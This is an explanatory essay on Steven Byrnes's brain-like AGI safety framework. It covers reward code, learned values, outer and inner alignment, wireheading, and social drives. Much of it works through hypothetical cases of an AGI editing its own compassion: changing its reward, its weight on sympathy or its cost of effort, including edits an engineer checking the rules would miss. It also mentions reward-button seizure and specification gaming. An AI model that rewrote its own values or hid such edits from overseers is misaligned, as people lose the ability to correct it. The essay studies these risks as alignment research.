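# Reward code, learned values and world model: what an AGI would change by editing its social drives

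## The parts of a brain-like agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do everything people can do with their minds, including founding a company and running it for years without help. A brain-like AGI would do this with learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Nobody has built one, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed in detail how one might work. He has published his proposal as a series of posts since 2022 and overhauled the series in January 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his announcement of the overhaul, states the central claim that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function that evolution built. A brain-like AGI's source code would also have a slot for a reward function, and programmers could put whatever they liked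 in it.

An AGI would be software, and sufficiently capable software could rewrite parts of itself. In a brain-like AGI, caring about people would depend on the code that issues rewards, the values the system has learned from those rewards, and the concepts it uses to think about people. An AGI that rewrote whatever makes it care about people could therefore be changing any of these three.

### Reward, value and world model

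When a person eats cake, circuits in the brainstem respond to the sugar at once, and the brain registers that something good is happening. This unlearned response is reward. In animals, the genome sets the rules for when reward comes. Programmers would write the equivalent rules, called the reward code, for an AGI. The number that the code outputs at a given moment is the reward signal.

A person can want a cake even when there is nothing sweet nearby. The idea of a cake comes to mind, and the brain estimates, from experience with earlier cakes, that acting on the idea would turn out well. In an AGI, the learned value function makes these estimates. It takes in a plan and returns a number for how good the plan is. The numbers are random at first, and reward corrects them.

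The knowledge that bakeries sell cakes, that cakes contain eggs and flour, and that they go stale belongs to the world model, the learned concepts and predictions with which the agent represents its situation. Knowing about cakes is distinct from wanting one, and both are distinct from enjoying the taste. A person with an egg allergy may know a great deal about cakes and not want one, a newborn can taste sugar without a concept of cake, and many people have badly wanted a cake that turned out to taste of nothing.

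Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, sorts these parts by where their content comes from. The value function and the world model belong to the learning subsystem, which starts out uninformed and learns from experience. The reward code belongs to the steering subsystem, which genes or programmers fix in advance. Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what software engineers call business logic, code that spells out particular requirements one at a time. For example, a tax program might attach extra forms for California and Texas and another one when a ledger reaches half a million dollars. An animal's steering subsystem has rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". If the animal is underfed, the rules produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and dull pain.

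An innate drive is a part of the reward code that makes some kind of event good or bad without prior learning. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, since nobody is born with a concept of debt. Differences in innate drives explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem may give reward for burying nuts and a human's for gaining social status, and the two cortexes learn accordingly. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on which game's reward it receives.

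Code that is fixed in advance can still contain variables that change, as a video game keeps track of a player's health without anyone rewriting the game. Hunger rises and falls in this way. Puberty shifts the strengths of competing innate drives as an evolved response, and Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that this is more like updating a variable than like learning in the cortex.

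Byrnes expects programmers to reward something like curiosity, at least early in training, because a system that knows nothing will otherwise not get started. They could also reward anything else, such as a better solar cell or a company's bank balance. Human social instincts would not be there by default. He thinks general intelligence can do without them, and cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these instincts but still understand the world well.

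### One cycle of the model

In Byrnes's model, the thought generator is the part of the learning subsystem that assembles thoughts from concepts in the world model. A thought can be a plan, a memory, a perception or a mixture of these. For example, someone walking past a bakery might think, "I'll go in and buy a cake." The senses and the world model limit which thoughts the generator can produce, so a person on a dry pavement can imagine being under water but can't sincerely think that they are.

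A set of learned predictors, the thought assessors, then takes the thought as input. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each trained to predict a single signal of the steering subsystem. For example, one assigns a high probability to a sweet taste soon, another assigns a low probability to pain, and a third predicts salivation. One assessor, the value function, estimates the thought's overall valence, meaning how good or bad the thought is, all things considered. Together the outputs form a kind of scorecard, a list of numbers whose format the genome (or the programmer) set in advance.

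The scorecard goes to the steering subsystem, along with information straight from the body, such as blood sugar, pain or a full stomach. Fixed rules turn all this into an actual valence. Most of the time the rules have no reason to change the guess, so the steering subsystem passes it back as it is. On the walk to the counter, for example, no sugar has reached the tongue yet, so the guess stands and the person keeps walking. At other times the rules override the guess. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on planning agents, Byrnes explains that a hungry animal's hypothalamus adds points to any plan that scores high on "will lead to eating", while an overfull animal's hypothalamus subtracts points from the same plan. The overfull animal therefore doesn't have to learn by trial and error that eating more is a bad idea.

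If the resulting valence is positive, the thought stays, drives the muscles and brings up follow-up thoughts about which cake and how much money. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the generator produces another. We can call these outcomes "endorsing" and "rejecting" the thought, though neither term implies deliberation here. Much of choosing is a series of such thoughts. For example, a person might think of going to the café, reject it, think of the gym, reject that too, and then settle on the café.

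At the first bite, the steering subsystem's own taste circuits detect sugar, and its fixed rules override the assessors' guess and produce a reward. If the reward differs from what the assessors predicted, an automatic process called credit assignment adjusts them so that the concepts active at that moment count for more or less next time. The rule is crude because, to a first approximation, it gives credit to whatever thought is active. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took it for love, and found out that evening that she was coming down with flu.

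Byrnes argues that the learning and steering subsystems work together as parts of one machine. He rejects the view that the learning subsystem is the real person, full of ideals, and the steering subsystem a source of primitive urges that the person must master. On his account, a hunger striker's wishes for food and for freedom both trace back to innate drives. It follows, he argues, that the brain evaluates the thought "I am going to alter my own steering subsystem" like any other thought. The assessors score it, the fixed rules process the scores, and the result may well be positive.

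### The temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard formula for the correction that credit assignment makes:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's current situation, s′ is its next one, and V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's estimates for them. The reward for moving from s to s′ is r, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones. The result, δ (delta), is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent had just estimated. The agent then adds αδ to V(s), where α (alpha) is the learning rate, which moves V(s) part of the way towards the better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′).

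As an example with invented numbers, suppose a visit to the bakery consists of two situations, ordering and eating, after which the episode ends. Eating brings a reward of 10 and ordering brings none. Take γ as 0.9, α as 0.5, and start both values at zero. On the first visit, δ at ordering is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Eating gives δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so V(eating) rises to 5. On the second visit, δ at ordering is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so V(ordering) rises to 2.25. The agent now has some wish to order a cake, although ordering has never brought a reward. After many visits V(eating) approaches 10 and V(ordering) approaches 9. At those values every error is zero and learning stops. If the cake then tastes of nothing, eating brings no reward and δ is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, so learning resumes.

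In this formula, the reward code supplies r, the value function is V, and the world model supplies the descriptions s and s′ that V takes as input.

Byrnes's model follows the formula only loosely. Textbook value functions estimate the discounted sum of all future rewards, but he thinks the brain's version estimates something closer to the next override, whenever that comes. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't strike anybody as twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. An obvious objection is that learning would be too slow. In the example above, value moved back one step per visit. If the brain's steps last about 0.3 seconds, it would take some ten million previous holidays for value to reach back to a plan made a month ahead. Byrnes replies that a concept can stay active over a long period. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and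 still active at the first mouthful, so a single lunch can be enough to attach value to the whole outing.

### Why the reward code cannot simply name a cake

A programmer who wants an AGI to like cakes can't just write a line saying that reward is 10 whenever the agent has a cake, because the agent doesn't yet have a concept of a cake for that line to refer to. The concept will be a pattern inside a world model that forms during training. Its location will depend on what the agent experiences and in what order, and it won't be labeled.

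Evolution faced the same difficulty. Byrnes's example in *Two subsystems* is a mouse and a bird of prey. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field often means that a bird is diving, so a mouse benefits from running without having to learn why. The genome cannot wire the mouse's visual cortex to the running-away circuit, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch. It may never learn one for expanding dark blobs, and if it does, no gene can specify in advance which neurons will hold it. The steering subsystem therefore has its own sensory circuits, which are crude but need no learning. It uses the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, for vision and a nucleus in the medulla for taste. For this reason, Byrnes would build both sets of sensory circuits into an AGI, and he disagrees with the common view that having two is a sign of clumsy design.

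Crude senses are enough to recognize sugar, heights and snakes, but not grades, debt, popularity or soy sauce, and people care a great deal about some of these. Thought assessors connect such learned concepts to the fixed rules. An assessor that predicts a sweet taste draws on the whole learning subsystem and keeps whichever inputs help it predict. Once the concept of a cake has formed anywhere in that subsystem, it becomes one of those inputs. Just thinking of a cake then changes a number that the fixed rules can read, even though the rules contain nothing about cakes.

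An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work relates this to an older puzzle, the symbol grounding problem, and describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that solves a small instance of it. Their system has an innate detector for one object setting another in motion, but no innate representation of a hand. Hands are very often what sets things in motion, so the system can use the detector to learn a concept of hands. It can then learn the direction of a person's gaze by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands.

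Programmers might be able to wait until training is over, find the cake concept in the finished world model, and write its address into the reward code. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained models, aims at abilities of this kind. Byrnes has four doubts about this approach. Some entries in a world model may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits of a good salesperson. There will be millions of entries. The system keeps learning, so an address found today may be out of date next month. And a company that keeps stopping its AGI for inspection may lose out to one that doesn't. Only the first doubt is about whether the approach is possible; the others are about practicality and competition. Byrnes himself suggests using such tools for a few chosen concepts. If he is right about learning from scratch, he has shown that nobody can name a learned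 concept in the reward code before training.

### Wanting things other than reward

Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planning agent of the kind above generally does not try to maximize its reward, though people often describe reinforcement learners that way. The agent chooses among plans by the value its learned estimates give them. Plans are made of concepts from the world model, so what the agent wants, in the sense of what steers its planning, has to be something it has a concept of, such as a cake, a finished novel or a working solar cell. It also cannot submit a hypothetical plan to the reward code to find out what reward the plan would get. It can only act, receive whatever reward comes, and let its estimates adjust.

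The updating as a whole still pushes the estimates towards agreement with reward, but this describes the training process and doesn't settle what the trained agent aims at. Similarly, sugar shaped the cake-lover's tastes without making them aim to activate their brainstem's taste circuits.

An agent that understands itself well enough will have a concept of its own reward signal, though, and could come to value that. Byrnes distinguishes two drives toward wireheading, the practice of stimulating one's own reward system directly. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward other things being equal, while one with the strong drive cares about nothing else. He suggests that almost all humans have something like the weak drive and almost none have the strong one. He gives several reasons why credit tends to go to things other than the reward signal. One is that if credit goes mainly to whatever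 slightly precedes the surprise, the reward signal comes too late to receive it. He calls another "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later the same person learns that certain neural signals predict it too, but the candy concept already predicts the reward well, so the error is zero and no update makes the neural signals attractive. In the bakery example, the error likewise fell to zero once V(eating) reached 10.

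These arguments concern how an update rule would behave, and they support "need not" rather than "will not". Byrnes says this too. He thinks controlling a robot with a literal reward button is a bad idea because the robot might or might not want to seize it. In the tenth post of his series, he warns that such a button could produce an AGI that tortures people until they press it.

### Where designer, code and learned values come apart

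That tenth post, Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2026), defines two kinds of alignment for a system with this architecture. Outer alignment means that the reward code matches the designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the learned value function matches the reward code, so a plan gets a high estimate when carrying it out would bring high reward. An AGI with both would be trying to do what its designer meant it to try to do, which Byrnes calls intent alignment. The definitions don't cover whether the designer's intentions are good.

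The makers of a hypothetical kitchen robot want it to bake cakes that people enjoy. They can't write "enjoy" into the code, so they reward five-star ratings. If the robot finds that it can get five stars by pestering customers until they give in, the code has rewarded something the makers didn't want, which is a failure of outer alignment. If instead the ratings were honest, but every cake that earned five stars in training happened to be chocolate, the robot may have come to value chocolate cakes as such. It will then go on baking them even for a customer who hates chocolate and will give one star. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the code rewards the right thing but the robot has learned to value something else.

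Other researchers call the outer failure specification gaming and the inner one goal misgeneralization. In a well-known case of specification gaming, a program trained to play Tetris learned to survive forever by pausing the game. Getting the robot to understand its makers better would not prevent either failure, because an agent can fully understand what they intended and still want something else.

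*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, introduced the terms "outer" and "inner" for a setting where an outer search process, such as evolution, produces an entire learning agent. Byrnes reuses them for a system whose reward code a human writes by hand, so readers who move between the two literatures can easily confuse the two uses. The distinction works best when reward depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Reward can also depend on what the agent is thinking, through the thought assessors. A mistake in a learned assessor then becomes a mistake in the reward itself, and it is not obvious whether to classify it as outer or inner. Byrnes believes that human social instincts involve rewards of this sort, and that such rewards are the only hope for a safe brain-like AGI.

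### What the proposal rests on

The two-subsystem model is Byrnes's hypothesis, although he says the basic division is not original to him. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume exists solely to run algorithms that start from nothing and become useful through experience. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes also compares the size of the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, across species. It takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning subsystem, but they can't show that this tissue starts out blank.

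More specific evidence comes from the cell types of the mouse brain. Recent atlases have catalogued thousands of them, and Chen and Macosko point out that the greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex or cerebellum, where most of the neurons are. Learning regions seem to grow by repeating the same few modules, while steering regions grow by adding new kinds of cell, as one would expect if each rule had to evolve separately. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and it uses the same terms as Byrnes, "learning" and "steering", so it is better to treat it as an interpretation of the atlases within his framework than as an independent test. Many of the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem may also have more to do with swallowing and breathing than with reward.

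The Asterisk essay reports that the responses of certain dopamine neurons closely parallel the temporal-difference error. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving its own compartment of the fly's learning centre, which looks like an ancient form of the array of assessors. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how close a sung note comes to the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so reward there does depend on learned content. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but describes the details of his theory as far from validated. It estimates that proper testing would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes says that his account is what he currently believes, not a consensus, and that he has reasoned through its central predictor circuit without simulating it.

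Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it has innate modules for particular subjects. Researchers also dispute how cleanly the parts separate in brains and in existing AI systems. The model may have little bearing on AI safety if large language models, which developers train quite differently, scale up to general intelligence. Byrnes thinks they won't, and expects brain-like AGI in roughly five to twenty-five years, though he is unsure of both ends of that range.

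If Pinker's side is right that the human cortex contains some concepts from birth, then human genes could attach reward to those concepts directly, and the argument from the mouse and the bird would be much weaker for people. It would be just as strong for any AGI whose programmers start it with a blank world model, because its lack of built-in concepts is a design decision that doesn't depend on how brains work.

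## What "social drive" can refer to

Suppose a nursing home uses a brain-like AGI whose programmers gave it something like human compassion. When a resident cries out, the AGI usually goes to help. Then the company that runs it announces that the AGI has edited its own software and reduced its compassion. At least four different edits would make that announcement true.

The AGI may have deleted the rule in its reward code that issued a reward whenever it perceived that somebody's pain had eased. Its learned value function hasn't changed yet, so it still rates other people's relief as highly as it did yesterday. It also still believes that the residents can suffer.

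Perhaps the AGI left the rule intact and lowered the weight on sympathy. Relief still triggers the reward, but when the AGI compares plans, sympathy counts for a tenth of what it did, so almost any other goal outweighs it, such as getting the floors clean by noon.

Alternatively, the AGI may have left the reward code alone and lowered the number its value function assigns to other people's relief. It would then be less drawn to helping, much as a person can stop wanting oysters after getting sick from them once, even though their tongue responds to oysters as before.

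Or the AGI may have changed its beliefs about who can suffer. If its world model now represents residents with advanced dementia as unable to feel pain, it doesn't take their cries as signs of pain. It still hurries to everyone else, and it would hurry to those residents too if it thought they were in pain.

The four edits change a rule, a weight, a learned number and a belief. The AGI stores these separately, so an edit can change one without immediately changing the other three. It may affect others later, since learned values depend on rewards, but an engineer would have to look in a different place to reverse each edit.

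People also change their beliefs about who can suffer, and psychologists study these changes as dehumanization. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report that researchers have measured how human a group seems to others by asking them which complex emotions they think its members can feel. Hostile feelings can also promote dehumanization, so a change in people's feelings may change their beliefs.

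### Circuits and dictionary words

Everyday words make these differences easy to miss. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains that by innate drives related to altruism he means circuitry in the steering subsystem that helps explain why most people sometimes find altruistic acts appealing in themselves, not altruism as a dictionary defines it. He expects that such circuits won't match neatly with English words for feelings. An AGI that searched its reward code for "compassion" might find only rules about faces, voices and arousal. It would then need a theory of how those rules shape learning to tell which ones to change.

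In his 2025 essay *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has seemed good ever since. His examples are world peace and a nap. The brain soon unlearns a desire that doesn't reflect a real pattern in the rewards. In these terms, wanting strangers to be well is a desire, although many people would call it a social drive.

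### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes proposed a mechanism for human compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). As with the cake, the difficulty is that fixed rules can't refer to a learned thought such as "Zoe is in pain".

His solution uses the brain's knowledge of its own feelings. Suppose Zoe walks into the room. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a flag in the observer's steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this flag turns attention away from the signals of the observer's own body, which normally determine which feelings are active in the world model. The thought of Zoe determines them instead, so if she looks miserable, the concept of misery becomes active. A thought assessor that learned to predict displeasure from the observer's own experience responds to that concept as it always does.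 The fixed rules can then treat the combination of the flag and the predicted displeasure as a sign that another person feels bad.

Zoe's displeasure then feels bad if she registers as a friend and good if she registers as an enemy, which is why Byrnes calls the whole mechanism the "compassion / spite circuit". Physiological arousal multiplies the response, so someone may feel equally warm towards a neighbor and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's moods, because more is at stake.

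Sympathy Reward is Byrnes's name for the pleasure people get when friends, or people they admire, seem happy, and the displeasure they get when those people seem to suffer. The friend doesn't have to be present, which Byrnes explains using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one that a person only has reason to think is nearby. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, people could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn not to worry about unseen spiders. He therefore thinks that the assessors feed into the reward itself, so that just thinking about the hidden spider is punishing. In the same way, thinking about a friend who is suffering in another country can hurt.

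According to Byrnes, this reward produces the wish to relieve suffering and much of the appeal of moral principles such as preventing suffering wherever it occurs. He thinks it also produces a wish to look away, because sympathy hurts and people can make it stop without helping anybody. They can think about something else, come to see the sufferer as a kind of machine, an enemy or someone unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is doing fine.

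None of these requires a change to the reward code. Friend-or-enemy status and arousal are variables in the steering subsystem that rise and fall like hunger, and the rest depend on attention and belief. A person can therefore lose compassion for somebody in an afternoon without any change to their innate drives.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, uses “Approval Reward” for the reward you get when the person you are thinking about is also thinking about you. It is strongest when the two of you are paying attention to each other. You feel good when that person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased, so you learn to want them to like you and what you are doing.

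The desire to be liked and admired doesn't require an extra circuit. Eye contact is one of the things that switch on the "thinking of another person" flag, and a person who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The circuit responds only to how Zoe seems to feel, but it often responds when her feelings are about you. Credit assignment therefore attaches value to being liked and admired, as well as to Zoe's happiness in general.

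*Social drives 2* (2025) derives several motives from this. People seek credit and avoid blame, because a friend's gratitude is rewarding and a friend's resentment is punishing. They also seek prestige, a form of status in which others are glad to see them and think well of them. Byrnes used to think the desire for prestige had its own innate drive, but now treats it as one result of Approval Reward.

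People also follow norms, mainly those of people they admire. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Pride comes from imagining approval. If your friends like baggy jeans, putting on a pair at home can give you a faint reward because you picture their reaction. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine such reactions up to 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing, and that the habit shapes how they see themselves and which of their own wishes they endorse.

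Byrnes extends the account to people who punish others for breaking norms. A commenter objected that a wish for approval could sustain this punishment but couldn't start it, because at first nobody would expect punishment to win approval. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts could start it. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry even without a norm. Everyone then learns that people get angry at whatever threatens the things they value, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to show a friend that you value honesty. The commenter found this plausible but wanted to know more about how a person comes to count as a friend or an enemy.

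Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward can also conflict. Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, but Approval Reward gives them a motive not to, which is usually stronger. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that a superintelligent AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. An AGI that strengthened only its sympathy could therefore become more dangerous to the people it cared about.

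### Which traits would change together

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit, so an AGI copied from Byrnes's model that weakened the whole circuit would lose compassion and also some of the basis for pride and norm-following. Byrnes thinks something similar explains sociopathy. In his theory, sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens both rewards because arousal multiplies the circuit's output. Drives that don't depend on arousal in this way, such as hunger, have their normal strength.

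Many people crave admiration without being especially kind, and others are kind but care little about being admired. Byrnes argues that the same circuit can still produce both kinds of people, because the balance depends on which situations trigger it. Someone who hardly reacts to voices across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly get the reward when others are thinking about her, so she will end up with a strong wish for admiration and a weaker wish for other people's happiness. In an AGI, changing what triggers the circuit could therefore shift the balance between the two, while reducing the circuit's overall strength would weaken both.

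Spite might be easier to remove. Programmers could permanently set the friend-or-enemy variable to "friend", so that the AGI would never take pleasure in anyone's suffering. Byrnes thinks such an AGI would still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in his model, people's own feelings help them recognize the feelings of others, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognize it. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, keeping it only during training, or finding a workaround not based on biology.

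Byrnes has also speculated about jealousy, though he calls this speculation premature. He would be surprised if the circuit behind jealousy and pleasure in others' misfortunes overlapped much with the one behind compassion for friends. If they are separate, programmers might turn off the first and strengthen the second beyond the human range. But he thinks it plausible that the sense of fairness grows out of the same innate reactions as jealousy. Removing those reactions might then also leave an AGI with no intrinsic wish for a fair world, a trait its programmers wanted to keep.

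He has already changed his mind about the related case of envy. He used to count it as a social instinct, but in the discussion under *Social drives 1* he describes it as frustration at being reminded of something one badly wants and can't have. A child can feel it when watching Sally drink juice, or when opening a lunch bag during a juice shortage. If he is right, envy has no circuit of its own, so an AGI could remove it at its source only by weakening its general frustration at missing out on things, which might also change how hard it tries to get them.

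Other researchers divide the traits differently. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What are feelings for?* presents pride as a system that evolved for its own purpose. In this view, pride motivates people to do things that make others value them, to advertise those things, and to take advantage of the respect that follows. Byrnes's account predicts much of the same behavior, but the two accounts imply different results from an edit. If pride has its own mechanism, deleting the circuit behind Approval Reward could leave some pride intact.

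Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, so it didn't have to evolve as a special ability. If so, compassion may have no innate trigger to delete, and an edit would have to target something learned. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He argues that brains can easily attach different feelings to things that are partly alike, just as a person can like feta and dislike tofu. He also argues that one's own pain and somebody else's are less alike than they may seem, so any initial sympathy would fade unless some reward kept it going.

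It would be hard to settle these disputes by experiment. Byrnes calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He also doubts that psychology experiments would help much, because he could easily explain either result. This weakens the support he gets from everyday examples such as the baggy jeans, because fitting an example is little evidence for an account that would fit any outcome.

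### A numerical agent

A very small agent is enough to keep the four readings apart, and it doesn't depend on whether Byrnes is right about the human circuit. The agent hears a cry and can either help or walk on. Walking on has a value of 0. The value of helping is

k·p·w − c

and the agent helps if this is greater than 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value at the start | Part of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
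| k | weight on sympathy when the agent judges a plan | 1 | reward code |
| p | believed chance that helping will bring relief | 0.8 | world model |
| w | learned value of another person's relief | 10 | learned value function |
| c | cost of the effort | 2 | reward code |
| r | reward on perceiving relief | 10 | reward signal, under a rule in the reward code |

With these numbers, helping is worth 1 × 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, so the agent helps. When it perceives that the person's pain has eased, the reward code issues r, and credit assignment changes w by 0.1(r − w). Here 0.1 is the learning rate, and r − w is the temporal-difference error from the bakery example, with no later situation to take into account. At the start r and w are both 10, so the error is zero and w does not change.

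The rule that produces r is the innate trigger, k is the weight, w is the learned value of relief, and p stands in for the concept of who can suffer. If the agent decides that the crying figure is a doll, p becomes zero, because a doll has no pain to relieve. But p covers more than that concept, since it would also fall if the agent came to think of itself as a clumsy nurse.

The weight k applies while the agent judges a plan, just as a hungry animal's hypothalamus raises the score of plans that lead to food. The reward r comes only after the event. In Byrnes's circuit, arousal would scale both, but the small agent keeps them separate so that an edit can change one without the other. It also treats c as a constant that comes from an innate dislike of exertion. A more realistic agent would have to learn how tiring each task is.

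The code issues r no matter who brought about the relief, so the agent could have learned to help by watching others. Suppose w began at zero and everything else was the same. Helping would then have been worth −2, and the agent would have walked on. But each time it saw someone else comfort a person in pain, w would have risen, first to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71. Helping is worth more than walking on once w passes 2.5, so the agent would have started to help after watching three other people do it. If the code had rewarded only relief that the agent itself brought about, w would have stayed at zero and the agent would never have helped.

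## Editing the reward code

The small agent's reward code has two numbers that concern other people, r (the reward for relief) and k (the weight on sympathy). Setting either to zero would count as removing compassion from the code. But an agent with k at zero walks past the next person who cries out, while one with r at zero keeps helping for quite a while.

The reward code does two jobs, and each number in it is used for one of them. It trains the value function by issuing rewards after events, and it weighs the drives against each other while the agent is still deciding. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures the training job as a little demon inside the agent's head that edits its desires. This editing can happen only after the reward arrives. The code weighs the drives with a short formula that turns the agent's current predictions into a score for the plan,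 so changing the formula changes the score.

### Setting the reward to zero

Suppose the AGI in the nursing home changes r from 10 to 0 one morning, and a resident cries out at noon. The AGI doesn't use r to calculate whether to help. Helping is still worth 6, so it goes to the resident.

The AGI goes even though it made the edit itself and knows that no reward will follow. This knowledge is in its world model and doesn't automatically change the value function. Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent can be fully aware of a gap between the reward it will get from a plan and the value it assigns to that plan, and still act on the value.

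When the resident's pain eases, the code issues 0 where w predicted 10. Credit assignment changes w by 0.1 × (0 − 10) = −1, which brings it to 9. The next experience of relief brings it to 8.1, and after n of them

w = 10 × 0.9ⁿ

The agent helps as long as w is above 2.5. After 13 experiences of relief, w is about 2.54 and helping is worth 0.03. After the 14th, w is about 2.29 and helping is worth −0.17, so the agent stops helping. Four in five of its attempts succeed, and in this model a failed attempt doesn't change w, so the agent will have tried to help about 17 or 18 times by then.

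The number 14 depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent would stop after two experiences. A milder edit might never stop the agent from helping. If r fell from 10 to 3, w would settle at 3 and helping would still be worth 0.4, so the agent would keep answering cries like this one even though it had cut its reward for relief by 70%.

Once the agent stops helping, it no longer brings about the relief that lowers w. If it works alone at night, w stays at 2.29 indefinitely. That is still high enough for the agent to help when doing so takes little effort. If a resident in the next bed cries out and the effort of helping is only 1, helping has a net value of 0.83, so the agent helps. Each success lowers w a little more, however, and after six the agent no longer helps even a resident in the next bed. In a home with human staff, the agent would also see other people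 comfort residents. The code issues a reward of 0 each time the agent sees this too, and twenty such events would lower w from 2.29 to about 0.28.

Setting r back to 10 doesn't make the agent help again immediately. Its w is still 2.29, so it still walks on, and if it works alone it will never receive the restored reward. Watching a nurse comfort one person would raise w to 3.06, which is enough for the agent to start helping again. Getting w back above 9 would take twenty experiences of relief, including that one.

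A harsher edit can leave the reward code and the learned values with opposite signs. Suppose r becomes −10, so that the code punishes the agent for other people's relief. Then w falls to 8, 6.2, 4.58, 3.12 and 1.81 as the agent helps five people, after which it stops helping. Its value function still mildly favors the relief that its reward code now punishes, and this mismatch may persist if the agent works alone and gets no easy chances to help.

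Deleting the rule may also differ from setting its reward to zero. The small agent treats a missing reward as 0, but in Byrnes's model the value function's guess stands unless some rule overrides it. If the AGI deleted the rule about relief and no other rule responded to relief, the error would be zero and w would not fall. Another rule would probably override the guess sooner or later, perhaps because the work is tiring, and the care would then fade at a rate that depended on how often this happened.

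### Adding a drive

A new drive also takes time to have an effect. If the AGI adds a rule that issues a reward of 10 whenever the residents sing together, but it has never heard them sing, its learned value for singing is still zero. It therefore has no reason to spend effort organizing a sing-along, and the rule won't affect its behavior until somebody else starts a song.

Byrnes uses cocaine to illustrate this gap. He has never taken it, and imagining himself taking it leaves him mostly cold, even though he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings and has read neuroscience papers about how it binds to dopamine transporters. He concludes that credit assignment updates strongly on intense feelings a person has firsthand and hardly at all on hearsay, so people can get addicted to cocaine by using it but not by reading about it.

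Byrnes's reward system would respond to cocaine without any editing, but he has never taken it. An AGI with a new rule in its reward code is in a similar position. It knows that the code would reward singing, but it has no wish to hear anyone sing.

The delay might be shorter in practice. A value function generalizes across similar events, so an AGI that already values laughter and card games may like the idea of singing. A curious agent might also try a sing-along to see what happens. An agent that already wants more reward for its own sake could read its new rule and look for songs.

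### Setting the weight to zero

If k changes from 1 to 0 in the original agent, where r is 10, helping at the next cry is worth 0 × 0.8 × 10 − 2 = −2, and the agent walks on. Its w is still 10. If it then sees a nurse comfort the resident, the code issues 10, which matches w's prediction, so w doesn't change. As soon as k returns to 1, helping is worth 6 again.

| | r changed from 10 to 0 | k changed from 1 to 0 |
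|---|---|---|
| Value of helping just after the edit | 6 | −2 |
| w just after the edit | 10 | 10 |
| Value of helping after 14 experiences of relief | −0.17 | −2 |
| w after 14 experiences of relief | 2.29 | 10 |
| Value of helping just after someone reverses the edit | −0.17 | 6 |

(The agent with k at zero gets its 14 experiences by watching other people help.)

A partial cut to k may not change how the agent treats a crying resident. The agent helps whenever k is above 0.25, so it behaves the same way at 0.3 as at 1, but at 0.2 it never comes. Raising c, the innate dislike of effort, can stop it from helping just as quickly. If the AGI raised c from 2 to 9, helping would be worth −1, and an engineer who checked only the rules about people would find them all unchanged.

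An AGI that wanted to be thorough might set both r and k to zero. If it works alone, this would preserve its care better than changing only r. It would stop helping at once and never experience relief without reward, so w would stay at 10. If somebody later restored k but overlooked r, the agent would help as eagerly as before, then lose interest after fourteen successes.

### Real-time steering

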